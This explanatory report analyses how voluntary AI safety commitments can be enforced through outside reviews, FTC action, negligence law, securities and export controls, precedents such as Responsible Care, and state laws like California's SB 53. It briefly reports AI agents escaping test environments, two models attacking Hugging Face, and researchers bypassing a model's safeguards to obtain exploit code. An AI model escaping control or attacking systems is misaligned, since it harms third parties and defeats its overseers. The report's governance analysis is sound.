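Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or to training that had made the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their agreement may therefore not hold for more capable models.

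Jurkovic and colleagues could judge Anthropic's argument, but they relied solely on Anthropic's own report for the facts behind it. METR got much deeper access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It examined internal data and interviewed staff over about eleven weeks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for such work, although developers give it model access and free usage. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI.

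METR's findings partly conflicted with Anthropic's published account. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and it said that the public report understated how much the work was accelerating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to that threshold among the changes to its policy since the previous report.

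The disagreement continued when Anthropic decided that its next major model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the company's threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz disputed that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model with fairly similar abilities, so it doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold, but it does make Anthropic's confidence harder to justify.

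Other researchers can't easily check METR's estimate either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

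Both reviews depended on Anthropic agreeing to give outsiders access. A developer that refuses access does not get a comparable review, so the best evidence about its conduct is probably what it publishes or reports in surveys.

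## What can hold a company to a commitment that no law requires?

A voluntary commitment carries no penalty of its own, but laws written for other purposes can sometimes apply to a company that breaks one. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims, courts can make a careless company pay for the harm it causes, and investors can sue over false statements. Customers can write a promise into a contract, and governments have less formal ways to press a company. How well these methods work depends on what the company promised. The most prominent recent promise in the United States is an accord that six companies signed in September 2026.

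### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, subtitled *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signing followed a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. In the most serious, disclosed in July, two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

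The signatories agreed that every company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
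3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The companies then commit to the four layers whether or not a law requires them. In that respect the accord is firmer than the 2023 White House commitments, which the companies meant to last only until regulation arrived.

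Trump called the accord "morally binding". As an analysis in the National Law Review explains, it has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. The text does not define an independent auditor, specify testing methods or require companies to publish the audit reports. The signatories also did not settle what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

Some deadlines followed on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories, with SpaceX attending as the owner of xAI. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting their controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Outsiders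 will soon be able to ask whether a company has met a deadline, which they couldn't do under the September text.

### Deceptive claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) sets out the agency's test for deception. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decision.

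Suppose a signatory announces that an independent auditor has checked its safety controls, when the auditor saw only a summary that the company wrote. The announcement is a representation that would mislead a reasonable customer. Materiality is harder to prove, because someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals probably didn't choose it for its audit arrangements. But a small business that gives an AI agent access to its computer systems may well have cared about them.

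The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can seek fines if the company breaks the order. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating the resulting order. An AI company that cares mostly about the next few months, like the impatient signatory in Glachant's model, may not worry much about a fine that could be eight years away.

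On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The agency had not said whether it had found any violation. The investigation also covers METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). The investigation began in the summer, so it concerns conduct before the accord.

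Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers internal records of safety incidents as well as marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. With both, investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew.

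A public promise is especially useful to the FTC under its current approach. The agency can also act against practices that are unfair without being deceptive, but Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs it, reads that power narrowly. In 2024 he objected when the FTC used it against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews, and the agency cancelled the Rytr order in 2025. According to *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. So a complaint that a company lied about its safeguards could succeed where a complaint that its product is dangerous might fail.

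The FTC may still choose not to act. Lina Khan, who chaired it under President Biden, told ABC that people should be very sceptical of the investigation, because Ferguson has said that Trump decides what the agency does (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)). Trump praised the accord as self-policing and might not want his own agency to expose its failure. But state attorneys general can also act, and eight of them sued OpenAI in October for allegedly violating consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

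### Is the accord specific enough to enforce?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord partly because the companies made their promises in public. In its view, this lets agencies such as the FTC punish a company that breaks its word, while companies stay free to choose their own methods and auditors. Zweifel-Keegan also thinks the FTC can enforce such commitments.

The newsletter AI Central takes the opposite view. It points out that the 308-word text relies on "should" and names no auditors, deadlines or consequences. It also argues that the signatories already do everything they promised, so turning the accord into law would mostly burden smaller competitors.

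Some of that criticism is too strong. The companies wrote that each of them was "committed to doing this", and they have had deadlines since December. Judging by the Future of Life Institute's index, a real outside audit would also be new for most of them. An enforcer could do more about some promises than others.

| Promise | Possible breach | Could an enforcer prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Robust" internal controls | The controls are too weak to catch dangerous behaviour | Hard, because the accord has no standard for "robust". The minimum standards due by 31 January could supply one, but each company may set its own |
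| Internal checking team by 31 December | The company has no such team | Fairly easy |
| External auditor by 31 December | The company hires nobody, or hires an auditor that it can influence | Easy if there is no auditor. Hard if there is one, because the accord has no test of independence |
| Board committee review by 31 January | The committee doesn't meet | Easy to establish, but the companies only said they would "aim" for this date |
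| Fixing the problems that auditors find | The company leaves a known problem in place | Possible with the audit reports, which an agency can demand even if the company never publishes them |

The accord therefore exposes a company that does nothing, but an enforcer would struggle against the more likely case, a company that hires a friendly auditor and sets itself low standards.

Deception law also has two gaps that better wording wouldn't close. It reaches only companies that have made a promise, so it can't hold Microsoft to an accord Microsoft didn't sign, and a company that fears enforcement may promise less. And it does little about a company that openly withdraws a promise. When Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with a weaker one, it published the new text, so customers who signed up afterwards can hardly claim that the old one misled them.

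### Negligence

Negligence law can apply even to companies that never signed a commitment. A person who was harmed must show that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused the harm. Statutes rarely list what reasonable care involves, so courts consider industry practice, among other things.

The Cato Institute suggests that the accord could become a custom that courts treat almost as law, even for companies founded after the signing. For example, if an AI agent from a seventh developer broke into a hospital's computers, and that developer had never let an outsider test its controls, the hospital's lawyers could show the court that six leading developers had described such controls and audits as "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". The developer would have to explain why it had done without them. The Cato Institute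 adds that this would take time, because somebody has to bring a case first.

A court can find a company careless even if it followed industry practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, although such radios were not yet customary. A court could likewise find AI developers careless for following a low standard they had all agreed on.

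Audits may also help the companies. If something goes wrong and a developer is sued, it can use a good audit as evidence that it took care. But if its board ignored an auditor's warning, it is in a much worse position, because the other side's lawyers can usually obtain the report before trial. This gives companies a reason to fix what auditors find, but it may also tempt them to hire auditors who put little in writing.

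Negligence doesn't require intent, so it fits harm by AI agents better than criminal hacking law does. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the US hacking statute covers a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer, as Zweifel-Keegan reports. A developer whose agent breaks into a system without being told to may not have intended the access. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable if they tell agents to run cybersecurity tests and the agents hack somebody. He is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The task force is due to report within 120 days of its creation in October (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI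 Responsibility Accord* (2026)).

Lawsuits come only after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it has. An attack with a biological weapon could cause more damage than any developer could pay for, so the threat of lawsuits gives companies too little reason to guard against the worst outcomes.

### Investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about facts that would matter to them, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic went public in November 2026. In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. That warning mostly protects Anthropic, because shareholders will find it hard to argue later that they weren't told about the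 risks.

A specific false statement would be riskier for a company. If a listed developer falsely told investors that an independent auditor had approved its controls, shareholders could sue once the truth came out and the share price fell. But these duties exist to protect shareholders. A company can meet them by admitting that its safety work is poor, and the public gains only if the admission embarrasses it into doing better. OpenAI has postponed its share offering, so it doesn't yet have the reporting duties of a listed company.

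### Customers and government testers

A buyer can turn a voluntary commitment into a contractual duty by making it a condition of the purchase. If a federal agency required its AI suppliers to have outside audits, a supplier that skipped one could lose the contract or owe damages, even if Congress passed no new law. The US government already sets conditions on the AI it uses. An order that Trump signed in July 2025 keeps federal agencies from using models with ideological biases, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

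Purchasing conditions affect only companies that want the sale, and the buyer may want something other than safety. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models* reported that Anthropic's relationship with the US government broke down after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the Pentagon flagged the company as a supply-chain risk. In this case the government, as a customer, was pressing Anthropic to drop its self-imposed limits.

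The testing agreements with CAISI work differently, because they give the government information but no contractual penalty to impose. A company that boasts about its safeguards knows that federal testers may have tried to get past them. CAISI can't punish a company that stops cooperating. However, CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also controls exports and in June 2026 used that power against a developer that had been working with government testers.

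### The interventions of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order asking developers for voluntary early access. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

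On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

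Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic received the order even though it had spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and other outside testers.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

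Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports on a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) made further public promises, including computing power for government research and expanded early access for government testers to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

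No law required these promises, but Anthropic could lose its foreign customers overnight if it broke them. No other pressure on AI companies works nearly as fast. The FTC, for example, took two weeks to send its subpoenas after confirming its investigation.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had simply asked it to limit the release (Raj, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*, citing Axios). OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards a wider release and said that such a process should not become the long-term default (*Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, objected to "the government picking the customers" but not to extensive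 safety testing (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT-5.6*). OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might harm it, because Anthropic's models had gone offline two weeks earlier.

The legal basis for the Anthropic order is open to challenge. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) that the department relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on rules meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. The department treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not one. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

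Pressure of this kind also lacks the safeguards that come with a published rule. Hoefer (2026) warns in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that one-off decisions can add up to something like a rule before anybody affected can comment. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. The Cato Institute similarly worries that officials could use export controls again, because nobody has said what the government may do to a company that breaks the accord.

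Secrecy also weakens the slower remedies. The White House annoyed smaller AI companies by keeping its August testing framework private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Customers can't easily show that a company misled them about a promise they have never seen, and a court would find it hard to treat an unpublished standard as industry custom.

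## What happened in other industries that made commitments before they were regulated?

Most AI safety pledges are less than four years old, so there is little evidence about how well they last. Some other industries have kept up similar pledges for decades. The American chemical industry is the best-studied case because its pledge covered pollution, which outsiders can measure.

### The chemical industry's pledge

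In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already losing public trust. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Polls also showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. The industry's main trade association responded by adopting a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and making it a condition of membership.

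Members accepted ten principles and six codes. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had expelled none for this.

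King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the reports that US plants above a certain size must file each year on their releases of toxic chemicals, which covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is. For each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level. A firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. This way, a firm didn't look worse merely because it was large or made a product whose production pollutes more.

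In 1990, firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than their peers, were large, or had well-known names. A heavy polluter has a lot to gain from the good reputation that membership can bring, especially if nobody checks whether the firm has earned it.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period, but in King and Lenox's main estimate, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. Lenox attributed the general improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

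King and Lenox were cautious about the claim that membership slowed improvement. When they controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative performance was no longer statistically significant. That test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were more confident that the programme had not made its members improve faster.

The effect of membership is hard to measure because firms choose whether to join. A firm might join because it is struggling to reduce pollution, and would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, partly addressed this by using information about a company's other plants. In an example from an earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, if local pressure in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more likely to join, its Louisiana plant enters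 the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, equivalent to about four years of the industry's average reduction. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants.

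The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matches members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

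Chemical companies probably had a stronger incentive to prevent explosions than slow releases of chemicals. An explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its staff and gets into the news, whereas a slow release mostly harms neighbours who may never learn of it. AI developers may likewise work harder to prevent failures that embarrass them than to prevent harm that outsiders can't trace back to them.

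Frontier AI developers share a reputation, as chemical companies did in the 1980s. The White House accord of September 2026 followed a series of incidents with AI agents, much as Responsible Care followed Bhopal. There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, so it should be easier for them to monitor each other.

But King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required plants to publish their releases, and they warned that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. Nobody outside the AI companies has comparable figures on how often each company's safeguards fail. King and Lenox also left accidents out of their scores because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a single firm. The accident study needed nearly 3,000 plants to find an effect. With perhaps a dozen frontier developers, a few years without a disaster would be weak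 evidence that their commitments were working.

### Did outside audits help?

The chemical programme had little outside checking in its first decade. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies they had promised to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were able and willing to share the information.

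In 2002 the association decided that outside auditors must certify every member. Debra Phillips, who managed the programme, later explained that progress had levelled off in some areas and that few outsiders supported the programme. The law had also come to require most of what the programme did, and the share that went beyond regulation fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% in 2002. The pledge didn't stop the government from regulating the industry, although it may have slowed regulation down.

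The association made certification mandatory from 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data from 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010, and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made the same comparison for emissions from 821 plants and found no discernible effect on average.

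King had been more hopeful in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he wrote that the industry had responded constructively to his study with Lenox after some initial resistance, and that his newer research suggested the reforms were working. The later studies test certification more directly because they cover the years before and after it became mandatory.

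One likely reason for the disappointing result is that the auditors certified management systems. A company could pass by showing that it had procedures for reducing pollution, without meeting any particular level of emissions. The outside audits promised in the White House accord could be just as ineffective if the auditors only confirm that a company's controls exist. Another possible reason for the result is that the law already required most of what the auditors checked, so non-members were doing much the same.

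Outside certification has a better record elsewhere. A 2014 review by Li and colleagues cites two studies in which facilities improved their environmental performance after gaining certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency launched 33/50, a voluntary programme to cut toxic releases. Several researchers found that it reduced pollution, and several others found that it didn't.

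Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members of Responsible Care received fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are those that a facility's current performance doesn't trigger. Members' overall chance of being inspected didn't fall, but they still got less attention from regulators, even though the programme apparently did nothing to reduce their pollution. This is a mild form of forestalling, since the pledge seems to have weakened the enforcement of existing rules.

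### The EU's code on disinformation

In 2018, online platforms agreed the first EU Code of Practice on Disinformation, which was purely voluntary. The European Commission assessed it in 2020 and found that platforms applied it unevenly across countries, used different definitions and provided too little data to measure the results.

The signatories agreed a much stronger version of the EU's disinformation code in 2022. They and the Commission intended from the start that it would gain official recognition under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*. The largest platforms promised to report on their actions every six months. Twitter, now X, signed the new version, but no rule prevented it from leaving, and it withdrew in May 2023, about seven months after Elon Musk bought the company.

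In February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, approved bringing the code into the Act's system from 1 July. X was the notable non-signatory among the major platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*. Signing remained voluntary, but the code gained a legal role for the largest platforms. The table shows how the rules now apply.

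| | Very large platform that signs | Very large platform that doesn't sign, such as X | Smaller signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commitments under the code | Optional to accept | None | Accepts those relevant to its service |
| Yearly independent audit of those commitments | Required by law | Doesn't apply | Not required |
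| Leaving the code | Allowed | Doesn't apply | Allowed |

A very large platform that signs the Code of Practice on Disinformation has to let an independent auditor check whether it meets its commitments. Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, counts 43 commitments, including labelling political advertising and cutting off advertising revenue for disinformation.

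In return, the platform gets a clearer way to show that it obeys the law. According to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), full adherence "may be considered" an appropriate way to reduce risk. But when the Commission brought a similar code on hate speech under the Act, it specified that following a code does not by itself establish compliance with the law, as Agence Europe's *European Commission officially integrates Code of Conduct on countering hate speech* reports.

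X's case shows the advantage of having a law behind a voluntary code. Before the Act, a platform could escape the code's demands by leaving. X is still outside the code, but it must address the same risks and satisfy the same regulator as the platforms that signed it. Without such a law, a frontier developer that abandons a pledge has no equivalent duty.

Even so, in 2025, seven years after the first version of the code, the EU could audit whether platforms did what they had promised but still lacked a good way to tell whether the promises were reducing disinformation. Hermanns notes that the Commission and the Board called on signatories to put into practice the code's "Structural Indicators", which are meant to help assess its impact.

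In some ways, the platforms resemble frontier AI developers more than chemical companies do. In both industries, a few very large firms dominate the market and hold most of the data that outsiders would need to judge them. Google, Meta and Microsoft signed both the disinformation code and the 2023 White House commitments. But disinformation is a constant and partly visible problem, so platforms and regulators can learn from one election and do better at the next. Developers and regulators may not have that chance after an AI catastrophe. Frontier AI also changes too fast for a seven-year move from promise to audit, because developers replace their best models several times in that period.

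### Self-policing under an active regulator

The most encouraging example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American plant operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In a 1994 study that King and Lenox discuss, Joseph Rees judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He attributed much of this to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

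The chemical association had much less power over its members. King and Lenox explain that competition law often limits how far companies can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement. AI developers could face the same limits if they tried to punish a rival, as teams do in the model by Han and colleagues. A government or an independent body would probably have to impose any penalty.

Nuclear power and frontier AI both have few operators, and in both a rare catastrophe at one company would discredit the others. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so a careful company was less likely to lose business to a careless one. AI developers compete intensely, and their technology changes much faster than reactors do.

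Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to study which ones followed through on commitments to police themselves. Facilities did so more often when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law, where self-policing could have done the most good, were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

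These results suggest that a government should monitor companies closely but not threaten them into making commitments. The US government did nearly the opposite in June 2026, when Anthropic made commitments while export controls were keeping its models offline. But the Clean Air Act had been in force for decades and its inspectors knew what counted as a violation, whereas CAISI tests AI models only when developers agree, and there is less consensus about what adequate safety means.

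Researchers may also find it harder to learn whether AI commitments work. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out, nearly all firms in a concentrated industry tend to join a programme at the same time, which leaves few non-members for comparison. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with more than a thousand chemical firms outside it. If every leading AI developer signs the same commitments, researchers will have no similar company from which to estimate what the signatories would have done otherwise.

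## How did US states turn company safety frameworks into legal duties?

Three US states have laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's governor signed the first in September 2025, New York's signed another in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Companies had been writing such frameworks voluntarily for two years before the first law, so legislators had examples to copy. A failed California bill from 2024 would have required much more than companies were already doing.

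### The veto of SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the 2024 bill, SB 1047. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computation, and some cheaper models that developers made by fine-tuning existing ones. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary texts by the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely (often called a "kill switch"). Companies that run large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were, and outside auditors would also have had duties.

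Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether companies were using a model in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He convened a group of experts to advise him.

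In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), the experts summed up their approach as "trust but verify". The state would trust companies to decide how to manage the risks, because they have most of the technical knowledge, but would create ways to check their claims. CSIS notes that the experts proposed testing by outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers (employees who report dangers or breaches of the law).

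Wiener tried to put the experts' advice into law with his next bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The state Senate had approved an earlier version by 37 votes to none, and Newsom signed the final text on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute uses January 2027, which CSIS gives as the effective date, only for the first reports by state agencies.

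SB 53 still applies to models based on their size, an approach Newsom had criticised in 2024, and it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to developers with large revenues. Newsom probably accepted it because it demanded less of those companies.

### From a promise in Seoul to a duty in California

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that the major developers had already made publishing them "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The Legislature therefore made publication compulsory, including for companies that had never promised it.

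The duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Outsiders have to estimate training computation, so they disagree about how many companies this covers. CSIS, relying on estimates from the research group Epoch AI in May 2026, counted only OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* put the number at about five to eight.

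A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. Six of these topics closely match promises companies made in Seoul.

| What companies promised in Seoul | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by early 2025 | Publish one on the company's website and review it at least once a year |
| Set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable | Describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them |
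| Explain how the company will keep risk below its thresholds | Describe the safeguards, and how the company reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself |
| Don't develop or deploy a model if the risk can't be kept below the threshold | No equivalent |
| Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessments | Describe the use of outside assessors, and disclose how far they were involved with each new model |
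| Assign responsibility inside the company | Describe the internal governance that puts the framework into practice |
| Explain changes publicly | Describe what triggers an update, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days |

The other four topics are technical standards, the security of unreleased model weights, responses to serious incidents, and risks from a company's own use of its models. Companies had already promised in the 2023 White House commitments to protect their weights.

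SB 53 doesn't require developers to promise to halt, which is the most demanding of the Seoul commitments. A developer that writes this promise into its framework has to keep it, but can later remove it by publishing the new text and a justification. In early 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause.

The statute also covers a narrower set of dangers than many company policies do. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

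California's SB 53 made a company's own safety framework legally enforceable. Suppose a developer's framework promises a biological weapons test before every release, and the developer releases a model without one. Critics could only complain under the Seoul commitments, but SB 53 lets the state's Attorney General sue for up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General needs to prove only that the company broke its own framework, not that anyone was harmed.

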